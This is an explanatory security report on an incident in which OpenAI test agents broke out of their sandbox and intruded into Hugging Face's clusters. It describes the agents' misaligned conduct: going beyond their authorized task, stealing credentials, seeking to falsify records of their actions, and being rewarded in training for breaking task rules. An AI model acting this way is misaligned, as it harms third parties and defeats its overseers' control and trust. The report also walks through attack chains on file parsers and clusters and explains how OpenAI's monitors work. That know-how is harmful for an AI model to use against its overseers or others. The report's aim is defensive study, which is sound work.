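Transcripts of the intrusion show that agents often knew they had gone beyond the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, which few agents did. A third held a key that could delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, but kept using its other stolen credentials. A Fortune article from late July, a month before the transcripts came to light, suggested that the agents may not even have considered the intrusion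 cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira was right that the agents showed some caution, but they were mostly cautious about doing damage, and this very seldom kept them out of Hugging Face's systems.

### Causes at OpenAI's end

The impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another approach. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board, probably because they kept working long after they had run out of legitimate approaches.

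The shared login for the package store made it easy for agents to find one another. OpenAI withdrew it after the outage, but the new message board needed only the basic permissions for installing packages, because the agents put their messages in folder names. Giving each agent its own password would not have helped much either, as long as they could all create and list folders in the same place.

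Training had also taught the research model to look for such openings. OpenAI describes a task in which an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a way to write files into the place that held the original, copied the original, and was rewarded. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took over the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded that too. OpenAI reviewed the model's reasoning and found that this kind of probing became more common as a training run went on. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the earlier message board was in use, so it had probably learned that a package store was a good place to look for other agents.

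OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it added the instructions and software that surround its public coding product, and the model's tendency to attack outside systems fell by more than 99%. OpenAI designed the test itself, knowing what had gone wrong, but the result still suggests that the same model can be far more dangerous in a laboratory than in the product customers use. A hub may be exposed to the model in either setting.

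OpenAI staff saw warning signs but let the tests continue. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On June 27, the responders who traced a suspicious scan to ExploitGym also found that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the staff on call let the run continue. After the outage, responders discovered that intruders had held administrator control of the store, yet cyber tests resumed two days later.

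According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI's own responders had described the board in June, but the information did not reach the people who could have kept the tests switched off, a failure that better detection alone would not have fixed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first remedy is to limit outbound access from its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. Separate controls at the sandbox and the wider cluster are supposed to enforce this limit independently. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet even indirectly through another service, as the July agents did. These workloads can get web content only from a service that supplies stored copies. OpenAI has also removed Artifactory from the research container service.

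The company also now requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in virtual machines. Unlike most containers, a virtual machine has its own copy of the operating system's core, so an agent that takes over the system inside it still has to break through the layer that separates it from the physical computer. In July this would have contained some of the damage on OpenAI's side, but it would not have stopped the escape by itself. The agents had already taken control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on July 9, and they reached the internet through the store, over a connection OpenAI had deliberately left open. The network changes therefore look more important than the virtual machine requirement.

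OpenAI is building tools to stop tests faster by letting staff halt all runs of a task, or all agents of one type, at once. It has locked away the research model and stopped all training of it and the models derived from it. It has also promised to train later models with penalties for unsafe shortcuts and more practice at resisting other agents' messages, but has not yet published results for these changes.

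The last change is to have other AI systems read the models' reasoning and actions as they work, and alert staff to signs of cheating or intrusion. OpenAI aims to notify someone within 30 minutes of detecting a worrying sign, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company claims that its present system would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July.

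A monitor reading the agents' reasoning could plausibly have detected the cheating before the first worker's secrets were exposed early on July 11. By then, agents had been discussing how to cheat for more than two days, and they made little effort to hide it in their reasoning. Although many wanted to falsify the record of their actions, they seemed to assume that no scorer would read their reasoning.

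But OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what to look for, and it hasn't said how often the monitor raises false alarms. If staff receive dozens of alerts a night, they will start to dismiss them. People at OpenAI had already noticed the agents' behaviour in May, in June and again on July 5, and each time the testing continued or soon resumed. An earlier alert would have protected Hugging Face only if somebody had acted on it, so the rule that staff must pause a run they can't clear may matter more than the monitor.

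## Uploaded files that can run code

Both of the flaws that let the July agents into Hugging Face's workers were in the software that reads datasets.

A file becomes dangerous when the program that reads it treats part of the contents as instructions. Some formats allow this by design, because a list of instructions is a flexible way to rebuild a complicated object. In other cases, a programmer added the feature for the convenience of trusted colleagues, and people later used the same code to read uploads from strangers.

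### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving an object to disk. When a researcher saves a trained model this way, Python writes a series of small instructions for rebuilding it. When someone else loads the file, an interpreter inside Python carries them out in order. Most of the instructions only create numbers, text and lists. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some import a function by name from the software on the computer, and others call it with values from the file. Legitimate models need both kinds of instruction, for example to call the library function that turns stored numbers back into weights.

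The pickle format lets a file call functions as it loads, so an attacker can name one that runs system commands. The command runs with all the user's permissions, before the user has asked the model to do anything. Because the format is designed to work this way, there is no bug to fix. Users can only switch to a format that contains no instructions, or limit which functions a pickle file may call.

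Pickle is still common, though less so among new uploads. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first includes older repositories that people still download. Recent pickle files include some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular has 7.2 million downloads a month.

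Pickle mainly endangers people who download models, but it can also reach a hub's workers because some data formats can contain pickled objects. The numerical library NumPy, for example, can store them in its array files, but it loads them only if the program opening the file explicitly allows this, which a preview service should never do.

### Scripts that come with a repository

Standard software can't load every model or dataset. If a model has a new design or a dataset has an unusual layout, the publisher may include a Python script to load it, which the user's library downloads and runs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) notes that Hugging Face and ModelScope both let developers supply such code, and that users trust the default settings to keep them safe.

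A dataset's script is meant to arrange the data, but a malicious one can do anything the user running it can do. This requires no flaw in the library, which is designed to run the publisher's code. The remedy is for the library to run scripts only if the user explicitly agrees. A publisher can often remove the need for a script by running it once and uploading the resulting table.

A hub's worker has no user present to approve these scripts, so it should not run them unless its operators have built it to handle hostile code, as Hugging Face has with Spaces. Hugging Face first said one of the July entry routes was a "remote-code dataset loader", which sounds like a script of this kind. Its technical timeline 11 days later, which Schneier quotes, instead describes a data file that made the worker return its own local files.

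### Data files that point to other files

That file was in HDF5, a format that scientists use for large tables and arrays. An HDF5 file usually contains its own data, but since 1998 the format has also let a file point to data stored in another file. When a program requests the first few rows, it receives them from the second file without needing to know that file exists. This is useful in a laboratory where people trust each other's files.

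In July, an agent uploaded a valid HDF5 file that referred to a location on the worker's own disk. The worker opened the dataset to show its first rows, and the HDF5 library followed the reference using the worker's permissions. The preview service then returned the contents of that location as if they were data. This gave the agents the worker's source code and its environment settings, which included secrets and access tokens. Heber (2026), who directs the HDF Group, the organisation behind the format, points out that none of the agents' own code had run yet.

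In *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*, the HDF Group calls this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a stranger tricks a trusted program into using its access on the stranger's behalf. According to Elastic, the agent had first tried to make the worker fetch data from an internal cloud address, but Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses blocked the attempt. The agent then switched to local files, which the list did not protect.

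Heber reports that Hugging Face fixed the flaw by changing how its own software handles external references, with no update to the HDF5 library. The HDF Group advises services to reject external references unless they need them, and to check for them without following them. It recommends the same policy for links to other HDF5 files, for "virtual" datasets assembled from several files, and for plugins, which the library loads as code. A service that blocked only the feature used in July would leave these others open. Some legitimate scientific files depend on these features, so a few datasets will lose their previews under a strict policy. The HDF Group is working on a restricted mode for untrusted files and asks users in *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* which features it should permit.

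The HDF Group also says the incident involved no memory error in HDF5. That fits the flaw described above, but OpenAI reports that on the same day an agent used a "distinct HDF5 technique" to make a worker read past the end of a block of memory and return some of the adjacent data. OpenAI doesn't identify the faulty program. Wherever the error was, a ban on external references would probably not have stopped this technique. Fixing this kind of error requires correcting the parser (the part of a program that interprets a file), and until that is done the best protection is to keep secrets away from the worker.

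MITRE's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) describes a flaw, now patched, in Hugging Face's `datasets` library. File names in a dataset's metadata could lead the program outside the folder it was supposed to use.

### Configuration fields that the program evaluates

A template is text with blanks that a program fills in. For example, a weather dataset might keep one file per year, and its configuration could give the location as a folder name followed by a blank for the year. This saves the publisher from listing every file.

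Jinja, a popular template program for Python, can fill in blanks, evaluate expressions, run loops and look up the properties of Python objects. Unless Jinja is restricted, whoever writes the template can use those properties to reach functions that run system commands.

To exploit the second July flaw, an agent put an expression in a field of a dataset's configuration. The worker evaluated it in Jinja without a sandbox, so the agent's text ran as code. Both July flaws were in the same loader, which followed the uploader's configuration. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* cautions that this explanation rests only on Hugging Face's word, but OpenAI's technical report, which draws on records from the attackers' side, gives the same explanation.

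Hugging Face has closed this route but didn't explain how in its notice. The safest fix for this kind of flaw is to stop evaluating the field and treat it as plain text, substituting values only for a short list of known blanks, such as the year. If a service needs templates, it can run Jinja in a restricted mode that blocks dangerous properties. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face's `transformers` library does this for chat templates, which are short texts in a model's files that put a conversation into the format the model requires.

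The restricted mode is a weaker fix because it must block every route to a dangerous function. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a gap that let a template's writer escape Jinja's sandbox and run Python code.

### Formats that hold only data

The strongest defence is a file format that contains no instructions to run. Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 for this purpose. A safetensors file contains a model's weights and a short description of how they are arranged. Loading it uses very few kinds of operation, and none of them imports or calls a function named in the file. Outside auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure. GGUF, a 2023 format that many people use to run language models on their own computers, takes a similar approach.

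Safetensors protects only the loading of weights, and only if the user's program loads the safetensors file. Many publishers keep an old pickle copy in the same repository. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats received 1.7 billion downloads a month. They also found adapted versions of well-known language models that came with an extra pickle file containing the training settings.

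The weights are also useless without software to run them. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) calls weights-only sharing a "trust-shifting" measure. Users still need the model's architecture, any custom layers and the code that prepares its inputs, and they gain little if they get these from the stranger who uploaded the weights.

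A file without instructions can still contain text that another program evaluates as code. trackr.live cites a 2026 flaw in SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang took the chat template from a GGUF file and evaluated it without a sandbox.

Safetensors also doesn't show whether a model was trained to misbehave. Someone could train a model to behave normally except when a particular phrase appears, and store it in a valid safetensors file. The format doesn't establish who published the file either. Digital signatures are used for that.

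The Parquet tables that Hugging Face produces from uploaded datasets have a similar benefit, since later users can read the converted table instead of the original. But the worker that does the conversion still has to open the untrusted original.

### Refusing code and limiting features

When people need a format that can carry code, the software that loads it can refuse to run that code by default. The machine-learning library Keras has a "safe mode" meant to do this, but it protects users only if the software enforces it correctly. In early 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw that let a file in a Keras format intended to be safe run code even in safe mode, by abusing the way Keras assembles a model's parts. While testing their own detection tool, Digregorio and colleagues found another way to bypass safe mode, using a type of layer that loads a second model from a separate file in a format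 that safe mode does not make safe. The Keras team confirmed the problem, which it already knew about.

A loader can also accept a risky format but allow only some of its features. PyTorch, another popular machine-learning library, has a restricted loader that reads pickle files but lets them call only functions on a short list. This loader has been the default since version 2.6. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 95 of 252 harmless ones.

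That test overstates the inconvenience because many of the harmless files came from a few libraries whose models never load this way. The researchers found that 219 of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files, or 15.4%, contained a model that the loader would refuse. This is still enough to weaken the defence. The text-analysis library Flair, for example, turns off the restricted loader so that its own models will load, and its users may never learn that the protection is gone.

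Kellas and colleagues built a tool, also called PickleBall, that reads a library's source code and makes a separate list of permitted functions for that library's models. It blocked the same 84 malicious models and rejected 51 harmless ones. An attacker may still be able to do damage by combining permitted functions, though the researchers knew of no such attack.

Lists of allowed features work better for a hub than for its users. If a worker rejects a harmless file, one page lacks a preview, and the hub can show a message explaining why. A user whose model won't load is more likely to turn the protection off.

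### What scanners catch

A scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it and reports anything suspicious. Hugging Face runs several. PickleScan checks which functions a pickle file imports, while ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, covers more formats. Both rely mainly on lists of dangerous functions.

The widest comparison is in Ali and Case (2026), *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They ran scanners on the 336 models from the PickleBall test and used their own tool, ModelShield, to check 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between late March and early May 2026. ModelShield loads and runs each model and records what it does to the computer. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. The last column below gives the share of those 41 that each tool detected.

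| Tool | Malicious files missed, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 | Share of the 41 new finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 56% |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 93% |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 100%, by definition |

ModelScan caught 89% of the malicious test files but only 29% of the new ones. The test files are older, and as Digregorio and colleagues point out, scanner makers have had time to write rules for them. The last column is therefore probably a better guide to how a scanner will do against future uploads, although 41 files is a small sample. The column also favours ModelShield, because nobody knows how many malicious models ModelShield missed.

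Fickling's results depend heavily on the set-up. In this test, it could not read PyTorch's usual packaging and flagged all 252 harmless files as dangerous. When Digregorio and colleagues tested an earlier version on nearly the same files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 38% of the harmless ones.

Attackers can download most of these scanners and adjust a file until none of them flags it. They can replace a well-known dangerous function with an obscure one that has the same effect. Ali and Case tried 15 functions, some well known and some obscure, and ModelScan detected 7 of them and PickleScan 11. Attackers can also compress or package the file in an unusual way that the machine-learning library can open but the scanner can't. Qin and colleagues tested seven such files, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling failed to scan any of them. A hub should treat a file that its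 scanner can't read as unchecked, not safe.

Scanner developers also take time to add rules for new flaws. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working attacks on Keras and another library to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. They did not disguise the files. Protect AI had written rules for one of the Keras flaws, but the researchers report that other scanners on the hub still did not flag it.

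### False alarms and rare attacks

False alarms are a serious problem because malicious uploads are rare. Ali and Case found 41 among 105,000 Hugging Face models, or about 1 in 2,600. Digregorio and colleagues ran 77,974 model files from repositories last updated in 2025 and found 23 malicious ones, or about 1 in 3,400. Both counts are minimums. Digregorio and colleagues only loaded the models, so they would have missed an attack that waits until someone uses the model. They also left out about 12% of the files because the necessary software was missing.

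When about 1 in 2,600 models is malicious, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches every malicious model and wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless ones. Among 105,000 models, it would raise 41 correct alarms and about 735 false ones, or about 18 false alarms for each malicious model.

The 0.7% comes from DITTO, which Qin and colleagues built. It follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then uses a language model to assess whether the file uses the functions it imports for a legitimate purpose. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all the malicious ones. PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it managed to scan. Many of the harmless files came from groups likely to cause trouble, so both tools would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary uploads.

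DITTO does better because a function's name often reveals little about its purpose. For example, `getattr`, a function that looks up part of an object, appears in attacks and in thousands of ordinary image-recognition models. But DITTO's results depend on the language model it uses. When the researchers substituted GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were mostly demonstrations that did no real harm. An attacker can also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in one preliminary trial, which is not enough evidence to rely on.

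Hugging Face's own warnings have the same weakness. Qin and colleagues looked up the hub's scan results for 8,859 popular pickle files. The hub had labelled 21 of them "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. It had labelled another 2,998, about a third of the total, "caution", and users will soon stop reading warnings that appear so often.

Tools that run the model avoid most false alarms because they report what the model actually does. Digregorio and colleagues found that loading and running a model was so predictable that a list of 4 to 21 expected actions was enough for each stage they tested. All 23 models their tool flagged were malicious.

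These tools can detect an attack only if it happens during monitoring. Of the 37 test files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful (some only printed a message, for example), and whether they count as malicious depends on the definition. Nine others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. Those nine misses are more worrying because a real attacker could write a file that does nothing harmful on any machine that looks like a scanner.

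Hubs also need to catch malicious files quickly, because people may download them before anyone notices. One of the 41 models that Ali and Case found gave its author remote control of any computer that loaded it. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. HiddenLayer found malicious code in "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", which was among the hub's top trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads in one day.

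Running every upload would be slower than reading it, but not impossibly slow. ModelShield takes 12.3 seconds to check a typical model, so one machine could check about 7,000 a day. Some models take much longer, so a large hub would need several machines. Because some uploads would contain malicious code, the hub would need to run them on machines with no credentials to steal and no route to the rest of its network.

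## Isolating the machines that process uploads

Even a hub that rejects risky formats and scans everything else should expect a hostile file to take over a processing worker sooner or later. Horatau points out that browser makers assume someone will eventually break out of the browser's sandbox, so they build further barriers behind it. A hub's engineers can plan the same way by asking what an intruder on a worker could reach next, starting with the machine that runs the worker.

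### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Programs open files, get memory and send data by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has more than 300 of these calls. Containers on the same node usually share one kernel, so a flaw in the code behind any one call may let an intruder take over the whole node.

The agents that broke out of a container at OpenAI on July 19 used a recently published Linux flaw. According to OpenAI, they fetched an existing exploit and adapted it to their machine, which gave them full control of the node.

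The easiest improvement is a filter that blocks system calls the program doesn't need. Software that turns a dataset into a table needs files and memory, but it never needs to change how the kernel works. An attacker can still try to exploit the kernel through the calls the filter allows.

Google's gVisor goes further and puts a substitute kernel between the container and the node's kernel. One component, Sentry, answers most system calls itself, and another, Gofer, passes requests for files to the host. Most attacks on a system call therefore reach Sentry rather than the node's kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than a virtual machine's because the host still handles some calls. Some programs also won't run on gVisor because it lacks certain system calls, according to *Shrinking the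 Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025). This incompatibility matters less for a preview worker than for a Space, since the hub chooses the preview software and can test it beforehand.

Kata Containers and Amazon's Firecracker run code in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. OpenAI now requires this kind of isolation for high-risk code.

### What stronger isolation costs

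*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) compares start-up times for all four systems. The paper promotes a rival product, Edera, so its ranking is probably more reliable than the exact time differences it reports.

| System | Where system calls go | Start-up time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker (ordinary container) | The node's kernel | 0.57 s | One kernel flaw can expose the whole node |
| gVisor | Mostly a substitute kernel | 0.68 s | Some programs won't run |
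| Kata Containers | The virtual machine's own kernel | 1.9 s | Uses more memory than a container |
| Firecracker | The virtual machine's own kernel | 2.4 s | Slowest to start in this test |

A hub would ideally start a fresh sandbox for every job and discard it afterwards, so that an intruder loses its foothold when the job ends. With Firecracker, this would add 1.85 seconds to each job, or about 15% to a typical ModelShield scan. If each of the roughly 6,600 repositories that users create daily on Hugging Face led to ten jobs, the extra start-up time would total about 34 machine-hours a day, which is less than two machines running around the clock. Neither figure looks like a serious obstacle for a company of Hugging Face's size, though updates to existing repositories would add more jobs.

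Speed after start-up depends on the workload. In a web-server test on ARM processors, *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found that Kata had the lowest throughput at almost every file size. But a worker that parses files spends much of its time computing, and for that kind of work *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes a virtual machine's overhead as small or dependent on the workload. Reading and writing large files could add more overhead, depending on how the operators set up the virtual disk.

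Virtual machines can even outperform containers on a crowded node. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes a test in which one program ran for 80 minutes while the researchers added up to seven memory-intensive programs. Ordinary containers slowed one another down because they competed for locks in the host's kernel (a lock makes programs take turns changing a shared record). gVisor slowed down for the same reason, and it was slower to begin with because it translates memory addresses twice. Firecracker's performance held steady because each virtual machine managed memory it had already received. On a hub, this would make it harder for a dataset that uses a lot of memory on one worker to slow down everyone else's previews.

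These studies measure time and memory but not financial cost. Most of the extra cost would come from the memory each additional kernel occupies. Kata and Firecracker also rely on processor features that some rented cloud machines don't offer, so a hub might have to rent more expensive ones.

A stronger sandbox would have done little to stop the July agents at Hugging Face, because they got out of the worker by using credentials and permissions rather than a kernel flaw. Those credentials and permissions would have worked just as well from inside a virtual machine.

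### Secrets within the worker's reach

The July agents read a worker's environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. These included Amazon cloud keys and a fixed database password, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), a step-by-step analysis of Hugging Face's technical timeline. Within 26 minutes, agents had posted credentials from the worker on their message board. No sandbox blocks this kind of theft, because a program has to be able to read its own settings.

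Environment variables are a convenient but poor place to store passwords. Delinea points out that they have no expiry date and leave no record of who read them. It concludes from the July case that a flaw that lets a stranger read files on a machine exposes at least every credential stored there. Operators can count those credentials in advance and remove most of them.

A preview worker could, in principle, hold no credentials. One trusted service would fetch the uploaded file and pass it to the worker, and another would collect the finished table, check it and publish it. The services would need storage credentials, but neither would have to parse the original upload. This takes more work to build than giving the worker a storage key, and the publishing service would still have to treat the table as untrusted.

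By default, Kubernetes places a service account token in every container, a credential that lets the program inside access the cluster's management interface. A worker that only converts files doesn't need this access, and operators can turn the token off.

### The service that hands credentials to machines

A worker that stores no secrets may still be able to request them. Amazon's cloud gives each machine access to a metadata service, an internal address where the machine can look up information about itself and collect temporary credentials. The service is meant for the machine itself, but containers running on the machine can often query it too unless operators block them. The machine's credentials usually carry more rights than the worker's.

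Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses had kept the data loader from reaching the metadata service, an internal cloud address. Once the agents could run their own commands on a worker, the list no longer applied. They queried the service directly, obtained the node's credentials and used them to identify themselves to the cluster as the node.

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz had used much the same method in 2024. They uploaded a private model in pickle format, and when Hugging Face's service for running customers' models loaded it, they gained control of the container. Dark Reading's *Critical Bugs Put Hugging Face AI Platform in a 'Pickle'* reports that the model was running in a shared Kubernetes cluster, and that common misconfigurations let the researchers view the cluster's secrets. In a separate test, they used a specially written build file for a Space to run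 code on the hub's side.

The 2024 research showed that one customer's model could give access to other customers' property, but accounts differ on whether the researchers gained that access. A summary in Wiz's threat database says they accessed other customers' models, Spaces and datasets, while Dark Reading reports that the secrets could have allowed them to.

According to The Hacker News' *AI-as-a-Service Providers* (2024), Wiz recommended limiting how many network steps the metadata service's replies can travel. A reply takes one more step to reach an ordinary container than to reach the node, so a limit of one lets the node collect its credentials but keeps them from the container. The limit does not keep them from containers that share the node's network connection directly.

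After a separate break-in affecting Spaces that year, Hugging Face moved Space owners' secrets into a key management service and abolished tokens that belonged to whole organisations, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. These changes protected users' secrets but did not stop an attacker from getting from a dataset worker to its node. noze reports that Hugging Face blocked containers' access to the metadata service across the cluster only after the July 2026 intrusion, two years after Wiz showed the danger.

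This oversight is easy to make. The security company SecureLayer7 observes that people rarely decide to grant access to the metadata service, because access is the default when nobody makes a decision. Even after the setting is fixed on one cluster, it may remain unchanged on another that a different team runs.

### Permissions inside the cluster

The node's identity did not immediately give the agents full access. OpenAI reports that when one GPT-5.6 agent tried to use it to list resources across the cluster and read stored secrets, the cluster denied the requests.

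Other agents got around this. A node has to supply tokens to the containers it runs, so Kubernetes lets it request tokens for their service accounts. One of those accounts belonged to the storage driver, a program that attaches disks to containers. Its tokens lasted 24 hours. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the driver's role allowed it to create containers anywhere in the cluster.

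At 19:53 on July 11, an agent used this permission to create a privileged container with the node's disk attached. A privileged container has most of its isolation switched off, so whoever controls it can control the node.

An admission rule can stop this. Kubernetes first checks whether an account may create containers, and admission rules then check what the requested container could do. A rule can reject any container that would run as privileged or mount the node's disk. Hugging Face had no such rule on the cluster, and it announced stricter admission controls in its July notice.

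Rules that block privileged containers need exceptions, because storage drivers and some monitoring tools require such containers. If an exception covers a whole section of the cluster, an intruder who can create containers there can run privileged ones too. The exception should apply only to the programs that need it.

An admission rule may not have been enough in July. OpenAI describes an agent that used access to the node's management program to "enter a privileged workload". If this means a privileged container that was already running, the agent didn't need to create one, so no admission rule would have applied. The storage driver's permissions were therefore at least as important as the missing rule. Newer versions of Kubernetes limit which services a node can request tokens for, but not whose tokens it can request. According to trackr.live, this restriction probably would not have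 blocked the agents.

The agents used their control of a node and the new tokens to read the cluster's stored secrets, including one object that held 136 keys. A single permission gave access to all the keys in that object. Encryption on disk didn't protect them, because the cluster decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it. If Hugging Face had stored the keys separately and let each program read only its own, stealing one program's identity would have exposed far fewer keys.

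### Separate clusters and private networks

Companies often run several clusters so that a break-in at one does not affect the rest. This fails if credentials stolen from one cluster also work on the others.

One of the 136 keys belonged to an internal connector, a service through which other programs reached Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector the same credential for many clusters and put it in a group called `system:masters`, whose members have unlimited rights in Kubernetes. Delinea reports that the agents gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second of using this credential. The connector also gave them a list of clusters to try, about 54 by OpenAI's count. Hugging Face has since shut the connector down and is rebuilding it.

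The agents used another key, meant for automated builds, to join the company's virtual private network (VPN), which treats approved devices as if they were on the same internal network. The key gave access to the build systems' part of the network. According to Delinea, the agents enrolled devices in the VPN 181 times, mostly from the application they had taken over on Modal. OpenAI says they used the VPN to bypass network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code.

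Tailscale, which makes the VPN software, confirmed that an agent had used a stolen key. It suggests that safer default settings or giving each program a verifiable identity instead of a stored key could have reduced the risk. Keeping VPN keys out of any cluster that processes uploads would also help a hub, since a preview worker doesn't need to add devices to the company's network.

### Outbound access

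An intruder on a worker needs to receive instructions and send out what it finds. Both become much harder if the worker can contact only a few approved destinations.

The July agents needed no server of their own because their program on the workers checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new commands, then uploaded the results to the same dataset. noze describes other routes through public services, including text-sharing sites and more than a hundred temporary addresses at a service that records web requests. When direct outbound traffic was blocked, the agents relayed it through an openly accessible Space.

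A list of known malicious addresses would have caught little of this, because the agents used reputable sites. A short list of permitted destinations is much stronger, but it would have left the agents' main command channel open if it included the hub's own address. Engineers would naturally include that address, because a preview worker needs to get files from the hub and send its results back.

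A better arrangement gives the worker no access to the public hub. The worker would exchange files with one internal service that provides only the current job's dataset and accepts output only for that dataset. An intruder could still hide data in the preview, which anyone can read if the dataset is public. But the intruder would no longer have a general connection to the internet, and would need a new job to receive each new set of instructions.

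An intruder should also be unable to change the restrictions. On July 19, agents inside OpenAI's research systems used stolen credentials to create public entry points to the company's cloud network, which may have exposed some internal machines to traffic from the internet. A firewall on the worker would not have prevented that. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

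### Which barriers held in July

The table compares the main barriers. It draws on OpenAI's report and on Hugging Face's timeline as Delinea, noze and trackr.live report it. "Absent" means Hugging Face did not have the barrier in place on the affected cluster.

| Barrier | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted web addresses | Held, then bypassed | It blocked requests for cloud credentials through the data loader but did not cover local files |
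| Keeping secrets off the worker | Failed | The worker's settings contained cloud keys and a static database password |
| Block on the metadata service | Absent | Agents on a worker collected the node's credentials |
| Limits on the node's cloud role | Held | Amazon's cloud refused every change the agents tried to make with it |
| Limits on the credential store and cluster keys | Held | Agents met 84 refusals |
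| Limits on the storage driver's role | Failed | The role allowed agents to create containers across the cluster |
| Rule against privileged containers | Absent | An agent created one and took control of its node |
| Separation between clusters | Failed | One shared connector credential gave administrator rights on several |
| Private company network | Failed | A stolen key let outside machines join |
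| Limits on outbound access | Failed | Agents used public services and the hub itself |
| Password on the preview service's database | Failed | Agents logged in six minutes after taking control of a node, but only read data |
| Private link to the hub's main database | Held | Two connection attempts timed out |
| Rules on what the build system can run | Held in part | They blocked changes to build scripts, though some of the agents' code ran briefly |

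The private database link is probably the clearest success. The hub accepted connections to its main database only over a private route and from approved addresses, so the agents never reached the login stage. OpenAI's report lists production database credentials among the secrets the agents collected on July 12. If any of those credentials were for the main database, only the network restriction kept the agents out.

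The result for the node's cloud role is harder to interpret because the agents sent their destructive requests as dry runs, which check whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out. The refusals show that the role lacked permission for those actions, but the agents might not have done any damage even with it.

None of the barriers that held depended on anyone noticing the intruder. This is especially valuable against agents because they needed so few steps to move between systems. Delinea counted only 271 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions, about 1.5%, in the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems. Alerts on strange worker behaviour are still necessary, but they may arrive after the intruder has taken the important credentials.

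Delinea considers the metadata service the most effective place to break the chain, since blocking it takes only a configuration change and no new product. (Delinea sells credential-management software, so this advice runs slightly against its own interest.) Blocking it would have been worthwhile but may not have been enough. According to OpenAI's report, the agent leading the intrusion read the connector's secret with a token from a worker's service account, not with the node's credentials. If so, an ordinary preview worker already had access to the key to the other clusters, and Hugging Face would also have had to remove the worker's permission to read that secret.

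## Deciding what users, programs and agents may do

The July agents got as far as they did partly because the credentials they found gave more access than anyone needed. Most of the credentials belonged to Hugging Face, but some belonged to its users. A hub can let users limit what a lost or misused token allows, even though it can't prevent every such loss.

When a request arrives, the hub looks up the account behind the token, what that account may do, what the token permits, and any conditions that the repository's owner has set. The request succeeds only if it passes every check:

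allowed actions = account's rights ∩ token's permissions ∩ owner's rules

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. Suppose the meteorologist's role in her university's organisation on the hub lets her read its repositories but not change them. If she tries to upload a file there with a write token, the upload fails because Hugging Face applies both her role and the token's permission. An administrator's script also fails to upload a file if it uses a read token.

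### Hugging Face's controls

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read token | Changes to repositories | Every private repository the user can read |
| Write token | Little beyond the user's own role | Every repository the user can read or change |
| Fine-grained token | Repositories and actions, as the user chooses | Whatever the user adds for convenience |
| Gated repository | Who may download the files | What approved people do with their copies |
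| Resource group | Which members can reach which private repositories | Deletion of any repository in the group, by members with the write role |
| Administrator approval | Which tokens work on an organisation's repositories | Administrators' own tokens, which skip the review |
| Service account | A program's dependence on an employee's account | Excessive permissions that an administrator grants it |

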